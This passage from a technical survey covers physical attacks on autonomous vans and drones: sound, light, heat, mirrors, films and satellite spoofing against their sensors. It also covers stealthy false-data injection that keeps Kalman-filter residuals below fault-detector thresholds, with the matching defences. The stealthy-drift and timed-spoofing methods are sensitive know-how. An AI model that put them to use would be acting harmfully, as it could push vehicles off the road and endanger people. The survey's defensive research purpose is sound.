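*f*ₐ = |*f* − *kf*ₛ|

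where *k* is *f*/*f*ₛ rounded to the nearest whole number. Take a vibration of 20,003 Hz and a digitiser that samples 1,000 times a second. Then *k* = 20, and the result is |20,003 − 20,000| = 3 Hz. Between two samples, the vibration completes 20 full cycles and a small part of another, so each sample catches it slightly later in its cycle. The numbers describe a slow rocking motion, three times a second, that never happened.

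Aliasing matters because control loops ignore much of the fast noise in their measurements. Xiao and colleagues report that flight controllers withstand most oscillations above about 5 Hz that sound causes in gyroscope readings. Aliasing can make a 20,003 Hz vibration appear below that limit. At exactly 20,000 Hz, every sample would catch the same point in the cycle, and the gyroscope would report a constant turn. A false rate of 1 degree per second adds up to a heading error of 10 degrees in ten seconds, unless another sensor corrects it.

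The same arithmetic makes the attack hard to control. If the digitiser's clock runs 0.01 per cent fast, it takes 1,000.1 samples a second, and the frequency of the false motion drops from 3 Hz to 1 Hz. An attacker who wants a steady false reading has to adjust for such drifts without seeing the sensor's output.

### What hardware can do about it

Each of these weaknesses has a hardware defence that reduces it at some cost:

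| Weakness | Defence | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Resonance | Sound-absorbing material around the sensor | Adds bulk and can trap heat |
| Wires acting as antennas | Metal shielding and paired wires in which shared interference cancels | Gaps in the shield and differences between the wires let some through |
| Saturation | An amplifier with a wider range | A stronger signal can still exceed it |
| Nonlinearity | A more linear amplifier | Some nonlinearity always remains |
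| Imperfect filtering | A filter that cuts off more sharply | Usually delays the genuine signal too |
| Aliasing | A filter before the digitiser, or samples at irregular intervals | A filter after the digitiser cannot remove the false motion, and irregular sampling only spreads it out as noise |

A sharper filter adds delay, which is a problem for a drone's fast innermost control loop. Greater sensitivity, which engineers normally want, also makes a sensor easier to disturb.

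A second gyroscope helps if it resonates at a different frequency. Xiao and colleagues suggest putting several transducers with different resonances into one sensor, so that a single tone leaves at least one undisturbed. This would require less rebuilding than adding a second inertial unit, which on a drone means changing the circuit board and the flight software. Neither design protects against interference through a shared power supply, because that interference reaches every transducer.

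Manufacturers rarely discover these weaknesses unless they look for them. Accuracy tests apply the quantity that the sensor is meant to measure, within its range, and check the result. A gyroscope tested on a turntable in a quiet room can pass even if sound would disrupt its readings. Electromagnetic compatibility tests expose it to radio interference, but only at specified frequencies, and an attacker can use others. Assembly can also introduce new weaknesses. System developers told Xiao and colleagues that vibration sensors in certain positions on a circuit board picked up resonances of the whole assembly, which a test of the sensor alone would not reveal. Datasheets do not list these responses either, so a carmaker that relies on its supplier's documents has no reason to suspect them.

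### How practical the attacks are

Xiao and colleagues rate published attacks by four criteria: what the attacker must know about the sensor, the longest demonstrated range, the cost of the equipment and its size. The range scale runs from 10 centimetres or less to more than 10 metres, and the cost scale runs from over $10,000 down to under $100.

| Attack | Range | Knowledge of the sensor | Equipment |
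|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound against microphones | Up to about 20 m | Little | Mostly cheap and portable, but larger for longer ranges |
| Sound against other sensors, such as gyroscopes | Up to 7.7 m | Its resonant frequency | Typically an audio amplifier, which is hard to carry |
| Laser that blinds an optical sensor | More than 10 m | Little | Under $100 and hand-held in some tests, but steady aim at a distance needs a fixed mount |
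| Radio waves against wiring and electronics | Generally short, often 10 cm or less | The frequencies its wiring picks up | Generally expensive and bulky |
| Interference sent through a cable | More than 10 m in some tests | The frequencies that affect it | A connection to the power supply or ground line |

A van driving at 50 km/h straight past a loudspeaker with the maximum range of 7.7 metres would be within reach for about 1.1 seconds. A parked van, or one travelling beside a car that carries the loudspeaker, would be exposed for much longer. Most of the radio attacks would need a device on the van, and an attacker who can attach one may have easier ways to attack it.

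These laboratory results could overstate or understate the threat. Researchers tend to choose conditions that favour their attack. They also tend to use general-purpose signal generators and amplifiers where a smartphone or a purpose-built circuit might do, so a determined attacker could spend less than the ratings suggest. Directional loudspeakers and antennas could extend the range.

So far, few people seem to have used false sensor signals in real attacks. At a vehicle security conference in August 2026, André Weimerskirch of Block Harbor Cybersecurity said that confirmed incidents in the car industry had largely been thefts and engine tuning, according to USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026). Another keynote, by Stefan Savage, who studies the economics of cybercrime, addressed why almost no one but researchers has taken over cars remotely. Criminals need a reason to attack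 as well as a method, and a false gyroscope reading is hard to profit from. Satellite navigation is an exception, because armed forces have strong reasons to interfere with it.

### False satellite signals

In-band spoofing feeds a sensor a false signal of exactly the kind it is designed to measure, so the attack does not rely on an unintended response. Better filters and amplifiers do little to stop it because they would pass the false signal along with the genuine one. Xiao and colleagues leave in-band spoofing out of their ratings.

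A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites, because it must solve for four unknowns: its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Radio waves travel about 3 metres in 10 nanoseconds, so small changes in timing shift the calculated position noticeably. The signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground, at roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts, and civilian signal formats are public.

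Jamming overwhelms satellite navigation signals with noise. The receiver loses its position, but the vehicle at least has a chance to detect the loss and rely on its other sensors. In spoofing, an attacker replaces the signals with counterfeits, and the receiver keeps reporting a position that is wrong. A team from the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated spoofing on a yacht in the Mediterranean in 2013. With the owner's consent, the team gradually replaced the genuine signals, and the yacht turned off its course while its instruments showed it going straight.

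Both jamming and spoofing have disrupted aviation. Finnair stopped flying to Tartu, Estonia, for a month in spring 2024 after interference forced two aircraft to turn back to Helsinki. The airport's approach procedures depended on satellite navigation, and the crews could not get a reliable signal. Jamming typically does harm in this way, by making a service unavailable. OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and dispatchers, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in early 2024 and about 1,500 a day that August, mainly near conflict zones. Some crews were shown a position far from their actual one, and some received false warnings that they were about to hit the ground.

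Those numbers do not measure the risk to a delivery van, because an aircraft at cruising altitude is in the line of sight of transmitters hundreds of kilometres away, while the horizon and buildings shield a vehicle on a city street. A van is more likely to encounter a small jammer in a passing car, whose driver wants to block an employer's tracking device. A delivery drone's exposure to distant transmitters falls between that of the aircraft and the van.

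An antenna array can defend against jamming by reducing reception from the jammer's direction. An array of *n* antennas can suppress at most *n* − 1 directions, and it costs and weighs more than the single small antenna on most drones. An array can also detect a simple spoofer, because the counterfeit signals all come from one direction, while genuine signals come from across the sky.

UN Regulation 155 lists authentication as the protection for satellite messages, and Europe's Galileo system began offering it on its open signals in 2025. Authentication proves that a satellite's operator issued the data in the message, but the calculated position also depends on when the signal arrives. An attacker can therefore record genuine signals and retransmit them a moment later without forging any data. A simple receiver that accepts them will calculate the position of the attacker's recording antenna.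 Whether this false position then dominates the van's combined estimate depends on how the software weighs it against the other sensors.

### LiDAR, mirrors and radar

A LiDAR measures distance by timing the echo of each laser pulse. The light covers the distance twice, so *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time until the echo arrives. An echo after 100 nanoseconds means an object is 15 metres away. An attacker who fires a laser into the sensor at the right moment makes it record a point where there is no object. A car can reject false points that conflict with the camera image, but Cosmos' *Warning* reports that carefully placed points can fool a system that uses both sensors.

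LiDAR makers can randomize the timing of the pulses or encode them so that the sensor discards echoes that do not match. Laser Focus World's *LiDAR sensors have fixable security vulnerability* describes how researchers have also trained software to look for the traces that injected pulses leave in the data. Neither random timing nor coding prevents a strong laser from overloading the detector.

They do not help against a mirror either, because a mirror returns the LiDAR's own pulses. If a pulse travels 10 metres to a mirror and another 8 metres to a parked car, then returns the same way, the LiDAR records an object 18 metres away in the direction of the mirror. It does not detect whatever is behind the mirror. In *MirrorGuard* (2026), the attacker sets up one flat board at the roadside and leaves, using no electronics and needing no access to the vehicle. The board can also make an approaching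 vehicle brake for its own reflection.

Yahia, Alla and colleagues tested mirrors on a vehicle running Autoware. According to their abstract in the USENIX programme, a mirror of 0.18 square metres that cost under $60 made the software report a vehicle with 74 per cent confidence and triggered unsafe driving. They consider reliable defences an unsolved problem. *MirrorDrift* (2026) notes that phantom points from reflective surfaces had disturbed LiDAR positioning before anyone caused them on purpose. A manufacturer that solves the problem for glass buildings will therefore also make this attack harder.

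Radar in cars typically sends a radio wave of steadily rising frequency. By the time the echo returns, the outgoing frequency has risen further, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. A transmitter that sends a matching wave with a false delay creates a false object. If it only repeats what it receives, the object appears no closer than the transmitter. To make the object appear closer, the attacker has to predict the next wave. Random changes in the radar's timing and frequency make that difficult, but as with LiDAR, they do not stop an attacker from flooding the receiver with noise.

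### Heat and thermal cameras

Some autonomous vehicles and drones carry thermal cameras, which work in complete darkness because they form images from the infrared radiation that warm objects emit. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to disturb these cameras with a $20 heat lamp whose radiation a driver cannot see. The researchers tested three cameras made for autonomous machines.

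The camera has to squeeze a wide range of raw values into the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image. It normally does this in a way that preserves contrast, but in scenes with very varied temperatures the method can fall back on simple proportional scaling:

*I*ₒᵤₜ = α × 255 × (*I* − *I*ₘᵢₙ) / (*I*ₘₐₓ − *I*ₘᵢₙ)

Here *I* is the raw value of a point, *I*ₘᵢₙ and *I*ₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest values in the scene, and α is a constant of the camera, 0.83 for the one they studied most. Suppose the coldest point has a value of 4,000, a pedestrian 6,000 and the warmest point 7,000. The pedestrian's brightness in the image is then 141. If a lamp raises the highest value to 24,000, the pedestrian's brightness falls to 21, hardly distinguishable from the cold background.

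The lamp does not have to be near the pedestrian, because the formula uses only the lamp's temperature. In the laboratory, with a pedestrian 5 metres from the camera, the brightness fell by 91 per cent when the lamp was 2 metres away and by 50 per cent when it was 20 metres away. The attack depends on the scene. At one typical camera setting, 19 per cent of the images in one driving dataset and 61 per cent of those in another collection met the conditions for proportional scaling.

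The second flaw is in calibration. Thermal cameras drift as they warm up, so every few minutes they estimate a correction for each pixel. Bhupathiraju and colleagues fitted a moving average to their main camera's corrections, in which each new estimate is about 20 per cent new image and 80 per cent previous estimate. After 31 updates, only 0.8³¹, or 0.1 per cent, of the original estimate remains. If a lamp stays in one place for long enough, the camera treats its heat as an internal error and subtracts it. After the lamp is gone, the camera keeps subtracting, which leaves a dark shape in the image until the next calibration. A lamp behind a stencil can leave the outline of a person. In laboratory tests of this effect, the lamp was only 50 centimetres from the camera, which would be difficult to arrange in traffic.

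The third flaw is a reflection inside the lens. Such reflections take the shape of the aperture in an ordinary camera, but in the thermal cameras they keep the shape of the heat source and appear on the opposite side of the image, where a detector may misclassify them as pedestrians.

In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the attacks caused the software to miss real pedestrians in up to 100 per cent of cases and to report false obstacles in up to 91 per cent. Detection accuracy still fell by 45 per cent in two systems that combined thermal and ordinary images. The problem is probably worse in darkness. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks, notes that driving software often gives thermal detections more weight when the ordinary camera captures little.

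Bhupathiraju and colleagues also changed the signal processing to recognise and suppress these effects. This cut the accuracy loss caused by the scaling flaw from 50 to 4 per cent and removed all the false shapes in their outdoor tests, although the attacks were their own. More frequent calibration would clear a false shape sooner, but a camera may provide no usable image while it recalibrates. The drone in *Real-Time Thermal-Inertial Odometry on Embedded Hardware for High-Speed GPS-Denied Flight* (2026) navigates by a thermal camera with this limitation, so it recalibrates during slow flight where possible.

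### Flashing light and merged exposures

A bright light can blind an ordinary camera by saturating it. Software can recognise some of these attacks. Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) describes a detector for laser interference that ran on a small computer and was right more than 90 per cent of the time. At 20 images a second, an error rate near 10 per cent would mean about two wrong answers every second, so a vehicle would have to judge several images together before reacting.

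Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) found in *Lights, Camera, Attack* that a flashing lamp can make a high-dynamic-range camera's image darker than it would be with the lamp off. To show both a dark road and bright headlights, such a camera takes several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merges them. The merging method assumes that the light stays the same between exposures, but a flashing lamp adds much light to one and little to another.

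In a test of the attack, seven cameras were placed in a dim room, 2 metres from a flashing lamp. The results were compared with those under steady light of the same brightness and under random flashes. On a Wyze security camera, the typical image brightness was 11.2 without any lamp, 68.2 with steady light, 81.5 with random flashes and 9.0 under the attack, which is good evidence that the timing of the flashes matters. About a third of the attacked images were at least 80 per cent darker than under steady light. An iPhone 16 Pro reached 50 per cent, while several other cameras produced brighter images instead. One camera that did not merge exposures also darkened by half or more in 27 per cent of its images, so merging cannot be the whole explanation.

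Domeke and colleagues also tested the attack on a parked car, with the lamp 3 metres in front of it. They used a comma 3X, a device with cameras that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. A traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23 of 100 images, and its contrast with the background fell by up to 90.8 per cent. OpenPilot had displayed a blocked path when an object stood in front of the car, but under the attack it displayed no path. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter, with glare around them. Domeke and colleagues do not claim that the car would have hit anything, and their simulations suggest that the effect drops sharply beyond about 10 metres and is slight in daylight.

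The most direct hardware defence is a sensor that captures bright and dark areas at the same time, leaving no gap between exposures to exploit, but this requires replacing the camera. For existing designs, Domeke and colleagues propose discarding any exposure that does not match the others before merging them. In 756 simulated night scenes, this method always caught the corrupted exposure and reduced the typical brightness error from 60 to 13 per cent. However, they corrupted only the longest exposure, and their unoptimised program took 109 milliseconds per image, during which a van at 50 km/h travels 1.5 metres.

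### Films and scratches on the sensor cover

Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich used a transparent film that bends light by a fixed angle to shift where objects appear to a sensor. Their abstract in the USENIX programme describes simulations, laboratory experiments and trials on an autonomous research vehicle. With a shift of 20 degrees, an object 20 metres straight ahead appears about 7 metres to the side, roughly two lanes away. The shift significantly impaired LiDAR-based motion tracking and camera-based lane detection, and could make the vehicle move into the opposite lane. Object detectors placed objects in the wrong positions with almost the same confidence as before, so a monitor that checks for falling confidence would miss the attack.

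Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker has to touch the sensor. But sensors sit on the outside of a vehicle, and a delivery van stands unattended in the street many times a day. Calipari and colleagues propose looking for optical traces of the film and checking whether the scene makes sense. If the LiDAR shows the van drifting sideways while the wheels and gyroscope indicate straight travel, one of them is wrong.

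Staff could also inspect the covers before each trip, which should reveal a film more easily than small scratches. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that scratches that look like ordinary wear can mislead software that estimates distance from a single image. The scratches produce a streak only when a bright light hits them. A fleet operator could replace every scratched cover, but it would mostly be paying to replace covers with harmless scratches.

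## State estimation: how false measurements pass fault detectors

Before an autonomous van uses a satellite position to steer, its software compares the position with a prediction and combines it with other sensor data. The software usually discards measurements too far from the prediction. To push the van off the road, an attacker needs false measurements that pass this check and still add up to a large error.

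### Predict, compare, correct

Most self-driving vehicles combine their position sensors with a Kalman filter or one of its variants. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found that 14 of the 18 papers on such systems at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019 used such a filter.

A Kalman filter stores an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. Take only the van's sideways position *x*, with the estimate *x̂* and its variance *P*. In each cycle, the filter first predicts where the van should be now:

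*x̂*⁻ = *a*·*x̂* + *b*·*u*

Here *u* is the steering command, *b* is its effect, and *a* describes how the position would change without a command. The prediction also increases *P*, because small disturbances have moved the van in the meantime.

The filter then compares the new measurement *y* with the prediction. The difference is the residual:

*z* = *y* − *x̂*⁻

Finally, it corrects the prediction by a fraction *K* of the residual, called the gain:

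*x̂* = *x̂*⁻ + *K*·*z*, with *K* = *P*⁻ / (*P*⁻ + *R*)

*P*⁻ is the variance of the prediction and *R* is the variance of the measurement. If the prediction puts the van in the middle of the lane and the receiver reports it 0.5 metres to the left, a gain *K* of 0.2 puts the new estimate 0.1 metres to the left. An uncertain prediction raises the gain, and a noisy sensor lowers it.

Residuals also serve to detect faults. When everything works, they scatter around zero with the known variance *P*⁻ + *R*. The chi-squared detector, which *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) calls the dominant choice in research, divides the squared residual by this variance and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold:

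*z*² / (*P*⁻ + *R*) > threshold

With several sensors, *z* is a list of numbers and a matrix replaces the variance, but the test works the same way. The threshold determines the rate of false alarms. For a single measurement, the common threshold of 3.841 gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of good measurements. A lower threshold would catch smaller attacks but discard more good measurements.

### A stealthy attack in one dimension

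A stealthy attack keeps the residuals within the range that the detector accepts as normal. Suppose an attacker has already caused an error *e*, the difference between the estimated and the true position. The prediction multiplies this error by *a*, giving *a*·*e*. The steering command does not affect the error because it changes the true and predicted positions equally.

A genuine measurement would now show a residual of about −*a*·*e*, and the correction would shrink the error. The attacker prevents this by adding *a*·*e* + δ to the measurement. The first part hides the existing error, and the second shifts the residual by δ, which the filter multiplies by *K*. The new error is therefore

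*e*′ = *a*·*e* + *K*·δ

Take a gain of 0.2, a shift of 0.5 metres and ten steps a second. Each step then adds 0.1 metres, and what happens to the total depends on *a*:

| *a* | Example of such a system | Error after 1 second | After 5 seconds | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A disturbance that dies away by itself | 0.65 m | 0.99 m | Levels off at 1 m |
| 1 | A position calculated by adding up movements | 1 m | 5 m | Grows by 1 m every second |
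| 1.1 | A pole balanced on its end | 1.6 m | 116 m | Grows ever faster |

The van's position belongs in the second row, since nothing pulls a vehicle back to where it was. But the attacker has to keep increasing the falsification, because if the receiver's reports were always wrong by half a metre, the error would stop growing at half a metre.

This attack raises the alarm rate only slightly. If the residual normally has a standard deviation of 1 metre, the chi-squared detector sounds an alarm beyond 1.96 metres. The half-metre shift raises the alarm rate from 5 to about 8 per cent. In ten seconds, or 100 measurements, the detector sounds about eight alarms instead of five, while the van moves 10 metres off course.

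*Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems* (2018) describes an attacker who can alter the residual and reverses its sign. Normal residuals are distributed symmetrically around zero, so the reversed ones have the same distribution and the chi-squared detector raises no more alarms than before, even though the filter now makes every correction in the wrong direction.

### When the error can grow without limit

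*False data injection attacks in control systems* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for an attacker to be able to destabilise a system without alerting its detector. Mo and Sinopoli assumed a linear system with normally distributed noise, a Kalman filter and a standard optimal controller. Their proof of one theorem contained an error, but the theorem is correct and they have published a sketch of a new proof.

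Jovanov and Pajic (2017), in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, call a system perfectly attackable if a stealthy attacker can make the estimation error arbitrarily large. A real machine has many states, such as position, speed and heading, so a matrix *A* replaces the number *a*. The matrix has characteristic patterns of error, its eigenvectors, each of which keeps its shape from one step to the next and is multiplied by a number λ, its eigenvalue. A linear system is perfectly attackable if and only if at least one pattern meets three conditions:

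- It does not die away by itself, so |λ| ≥ 1.
- The attacker controls every sensor that would reveal it.
- The attacker can produce it by falsifying those sensors, starting from no error.

The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the model, the filter and the detector. It also shows why engineers combine sensors. A sideways drift of the van meets the first condition, but both the satellite receiver and the LiDAR's map matching would reveal it, so an attacker who controls only the receiver does not meet the second condition.

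Khazraei's dissertation, *Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), examines systems with bounded noise whose estimator looks for the smallest set of compromised sensors that could explain the data. With one type of detector, some of these systems are perfectly attackable even if every error pattern dies away. A second detector, which also rejects large jumps between successive estimates, prevents perfect attacks on these systems.

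### Stealth against any detector

These results leave open whether a better detector would catch the attack. Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, therefore define stealth without reference to a particular detector. An attack is ε-stealthy if, for every possible detector and at every time,

P(alarm during the attack) − P(alarm without it) ≤ ε

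If ε is 0.01, a detector with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent has at most a 6 per cent chance of detecting the attack, however it combines past measurements.

The main theorem covers nonlinear systems, which include most real vehicles, and has two conditions. First, with the controller running, a small difference *d*₀ in the system's starting point must shrink exponentially fast, to at most κ·*d*₀·λᵗ after *t* steps, where κ is a constant and λ is less than 1. Second, without feedback, some arbitrarily small differences must grow beyond any limit. If both conditions hold, an attacker with perfect knowledge can cause an arbitrarily large deviation with an arbitrarily small ε.

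The attacker simulates a copy of the machine that starts in a very slightly different state and receives the same commands, then reports what the copy's sensors would measure. The control system soon follows the copy, which behaves normally, while the real machine moves away from it. Good control helps to hide the attack because it makes the small initial disturbance fade faster.

In the one-dimensional example with *a* = 1.1, suppose the imaginary machine starts 1 centimetre from the real one. The two are 1.2 metres apart after five seconds and 138 metres apart after ten. The shift in the residual starts at 1 centimetre and shrinks by 12 per cent at every step. With the residual noise of 1 metre assumed above, the theorem's formula limits any detector's advantage to about 1.5 percentage points. This attack would not work with *a* = 1, because the gap would stay at 1 centimetre. The van's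 attacker has to keep pushing, and a constant push leaves a trace that builds up over time.

The result depends on noise, because without it every measurement would be exactly predictable and even the smallest falsification could reveal the attack.

Khazraei's dissertation extends the analysis with neural networks that learn to generate the false measurements from only part of the information available while the system runs. The attacker does not need to derive the measurements from equations, which makes the attack easier to apply to complicated machines. The targets were simulations of an inverted pendulum, a self-driving car and a drone, each with a nonlinear version of the Kalman filter and a chi-squared detector. Success in a simulator does not guarantee that the attack will evade other means of detection.

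Many published attacks on image recognition are designed to change a single output, without accounting for what happens afterwards. If a false image makes a camera-guided drone move, its satellite receiver and inertial unit register the movement, and the mismatch between their readings and the image can expose the attack. Khazraei therefore altered the images of a landing marker and the other sensor data together, keeping them consistent over time. In a robotics simulator, this disrupted landing and the tracking of a ground vehicle, and the drone's anomaly detectors did not recognise the attack.

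### How a satellite signal can take over a fused estimate

Shen and colleagues tested whether combining sensors protects a vehicle. Their main target was the localisation software of Baidu's Apollo, a self-driving system used in robotaxis in China. The software combines satellite positions, LiDAR map matching and inertial data in a Kalman filter and rejects outliers with a chi-squared test. Its position error is normally about 5 centimetres. On a local road, a car has to deviate by about 0.9 metres to leave the road and by 2.4 metres to enter the opposite lane.

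The researchers first searched for the most damaging false satellite positions in each ten-second stretch of a recorded drive. In 76 per cent of the stretches, even these could not push the estimate far enough to take the car off the road. The first false position moved the estimate by at most 6 centimetres, and five LiDAR positions corrected most of that error before the next satellite position arrived. But in 14 per cent of the stretches, the error exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially.

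The filter was unusually uncertain in those stretches, either because the LiDAR matched the map poorly or because earlier measurements had been noisy. The equations show why this matters. Suppose the satellite position has a variance of 0.04 square metres:

| Variance of the prediction | Gain | Largest residual that passes the test | Largest resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m² | 0.2 | 0.44 m | 0.09 m |
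| 0.16 m² | 0.8 | 0.88 m | 0.70 m |

The uncertain filter accepts a false position twice as far away and moves four times the fraction of the distance towards it, so the possible error is eight times as large. Once the estimate has moved far enough, the correct LiDAR positions fail the outlier test and the filter discards them. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. The attacker has falsified only one sensor, but the outlier test has removed the other, and the system now meets the second condition for perfect attackability.

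An attacker cannot see when the filter is uncertain, so the proposed attack infers it from the victim's position in its lane. A car follows the victim and sends it false satellite signals with a small constant error. If the victim drifts unusually far from the middle of its lane, the filter is probably uncertain, and the attacker quickly increases the error. On six recorded drives, with two minutes for each attempt, the attack succeeded in at least 97 per cent of attempts to move the victim off the road and 91 per cent of attempts to move it into the wrong lane. Those rates use the best attack settings for each drive, which an attacker could not know beforehand. With settings chosen on other drives, the average rates were 84 and 81 per cent.

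Shen and colleagues tested the attack only on recordings and in simulations, because the law restricts satellite spoofing. For five of the six drives, they had no suitable map and fed the filter ideal LiDAR positions, which should have made the attack harder. In a simulator, the attack made the complete Apollo system drive into a road barrier and a stop sign. The researchers informed 29 companies. According to Synced (2021), 17 had started to investigate and one was working on a fix.

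Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Ghost Navigator* that the vehicle's movement, which Shen's team had considered unimportant, also affects the attack. Acceleration increases the gain for satellite positions, and higher speed increases the resulting deviation. An attacker can observe both from outside the vehicle, without first probing the filter. On one set of recordings, with deliberately large spoofing errors, attacks timed in this way took the car off the road in 82 per cent of attempts, compared with 59.5 per cent for the older method. The older method's rate was far below those Shen's team reported, so success depends heavily on how accurately the attacker can place the false signal.

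Zhang and colleagues also made a real vehicle running Apollo hit the kerb at low speed, by giving it falsified position data rather than using a radio transmitter. This shows that the steering follows the false estimate, but not that a transmitter in a moving car could deceive the receiver precisely enough.

### Do attackers know enough?

Much of the theory assumes an attacker who knows the model, the filter's gain and its current estimate. Few real attackers would know all three, so a manufacturer might conclude that it can ignore the theorems.

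The need for a model is the weakest part of this objection. For linear systems, Khazraei and Pajic show that the attacker needs to know only two matrices, one describing how the state changes over time and the other how the sensors measure it. The attacker doesn't need to know the controller or the filter's gain. For a vehicle's position, the first matrix comes largely from ordinary mechanics. An attacker can also study another vehicle of the same type, and Shen and colleagues estimate that finding good attack settings this way would take at most half a day.

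The current estimate is harder to obtain, and without it the attacker does not know how much existing error to hide. Khazraei and Pajic consider an attacker who can only estimate the state, for example with separate sensors. The attack can still work, but only under further conditions, and how well it stays hidden depends on how accurate the attacker's estimate is. The error is easier to estimate for a self-driving vehicle than for most machines. The vehicle steers its estimated position to the middle of the lane, so anyone driving behind it can see roughly how large the error is from how far the vehicle is from the middle.

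An attacker with limited knowledge is therefore less likely to succeed, but still can. A vehicle that resists nine attempts out of ten may still hit somebody on the tenth, although each failed attempt gives the operator a chance to notice the attack.

### Detectors with a memory

A chi-squared detector that examines one residual at a time cannot distinguish a small constant shift from noise. Averaging the last 100 residuals reduces the noise in the worked example from 1 metre to 10 centimetres, so a half-metre shift stands out clearly. But collecting 100 residuals takes ten seconds, and by then the van is 10 metres off course. Averaging 25 residuals allows the detector to react after 2.5 seconds, when the van is 2.5 metres off course, but raises the risk of a false alarm.

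The attacker can respond by reducing the shift to 5 centimetres, half the noise remaining in the average of 100. This shift still moves the van by 10 centimetres a second, enough to take it off a local road in nine seconds.

Another detector, CUSUM (cumulative sum), adds up how far each squared residual exceeds an allowance and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) studies how much damage an attacker with perfect knowledge could do without triggering a CUSUM or chi-squared detector. Engineers can use this to compare detectors by the damage an undetected attack could still do, which is more useful than comparing how often they catch one particular attack.

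Jovanov and Pajic show that the condition for perfect attackability stays the same for a broad class of detectors, including ones that sum squared residuals over a time window. A detector with a longer memory forces the attacker to take more time, but it doesn't limit how large the error can grow. Zhang and colleagues likewise expect that monitoring the filter's internal state would often miss an attack that builds up gradually.

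### Authenticating some of the data

If the attacker alters messages on the van's internal network, the sensors can add a message authentication code, a short check value that nobody can calculate without a secret key. Doing this for every message may overload the network, because a basic message on a CAN bus, the standard network between a car's control units, has room for only 64 bits of data.

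Jovanov and Pajic prove that occasional authentication is enough to keep the expected estimation error bounded, even if the attacker can alter all the other messages and knows when the authenticated ones will come. The sensors must authenticate short blocks of successive measurements, with a fixed maximum interval between blocks. The number of measurements required in each block is at most the number of error patterns that do not die away. In three automotive case studies, control performance remained satisfactory with less than 10 per cent of the messages authenticated.

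In the one-dimensional example, where *a* = 1, authenticating a single measurement at a time is enough, because the attacker cannot add anything to it and the whole existing error shows up in the residual. To stay within the permitted shift of half a metre, the attacker must first bring the error back down to half a metre. The expected error cannot exceed 0.9 metres with one authenticated measurement a second, or 0.6 metres with two. Without authentication, it would grow by 1 metre every second. An engineer can therefore choose the interval between authenticated measurements according to how far the van may safely stray.

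The guarantee covers messages altered between the sensor and the estimator, but not measurements from a satellite receiver already spoofed by a false radio signal. *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* (2016) proposes encoding the sensor data before transmission, a method with the same limitation.

Shen and colleagues recommend guarding against satellite spoofing with an independent check, such as a camera that detects lane markings. Worn markings and intentional lane changes would cause false alarms, and an attacker could also try to deceive the camera. Even a perfect alarm would leave the vehicle without a reliable position, perhaps while it is on a motorway.

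### Watermarks in the commands

A watermark is a small random signal that the controller adds to its own commands. For example, the van might make tiny steering movements that follow a secret sequence. The filter has the sequence and predicts its effect, so genuine measurements produce normal residuals. If an attacker replays old measurements, they do not reflect the current movements, and the residuals begin to correlate with the secret sequence. Watermarks are useful because replayed data can pass a chi-squared detector in some linear control systems, as Khazraei notes from earlier research.

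The guarantee is statistical. At a given false-alarm rate, detection is more likely when the replay lasts longer or the watermark is stronger. A stronger watermark also makes the van steer less smoothly and wears its actuators faster.

A watermark does not stop the drift attack in the worked example, because the attacker adds an error to the genuine measurement, which still contains the van's response to the secret movements. The steering command, including any watermark in it, cancels out of the equation for the error. If a spoofer follows the van and calculates each false position from its actual one, the false positions would also include this response, provided the tracking is quick and accurate enough.

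## Learned perception: physical objects and patterns that mislead it

A van with an exact position fix can still hit a pedestrian if its perception software does not recognise one. Most of that software consists of neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote. A printed poster or a few stripes can mislead such a network even when the camera records the scene accurately. The error can quickly affect braking because, as Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri point out in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, perception results go straight into planning and control with little or no human oversight.

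### From pixels to objects

A camera image reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The first layers multiply neighbouring numbers by learned weights and add the results, which gives high values at an edge or a spot of a certain colour. Later layers combine these values in the same way to detect larger patterns, such as a wheel and then part of a car. The last layers propose many boxes, each with a position, size, label and confidence between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes below a confidence threshold, and where several boxes cover the same object, it keeps the one with the highest confidence.

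Many LiDAR detectors divide the space around the vehicle into small cells, summarise the laser points in each cell as a few numbers, and pass this grid through the same kind of layers.

Training adjusts the network's weights until its boxes match the examples, without defining a pedestrian or a stop sign, so the network may rely on different features from those that people use. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested this with computer-generated pictures of stop signs that each lacked one feature. When the word "STOP" was missing, people recognised a stop sign in 19 per cent of cases and a detector in 82 per cent. Removing the octagonal shape affected the detector more, lowering its rate to 62 per cent. An attacker can use this difference to make a picture that the detector recognises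 as a sign but people do not.

### Why small changes add up

Suppose that a detector's confidence depends on a weighted sum of its inputs, *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ. An attacker who changes every input by at most ε, always in the direction that lowers the sum, changes it by

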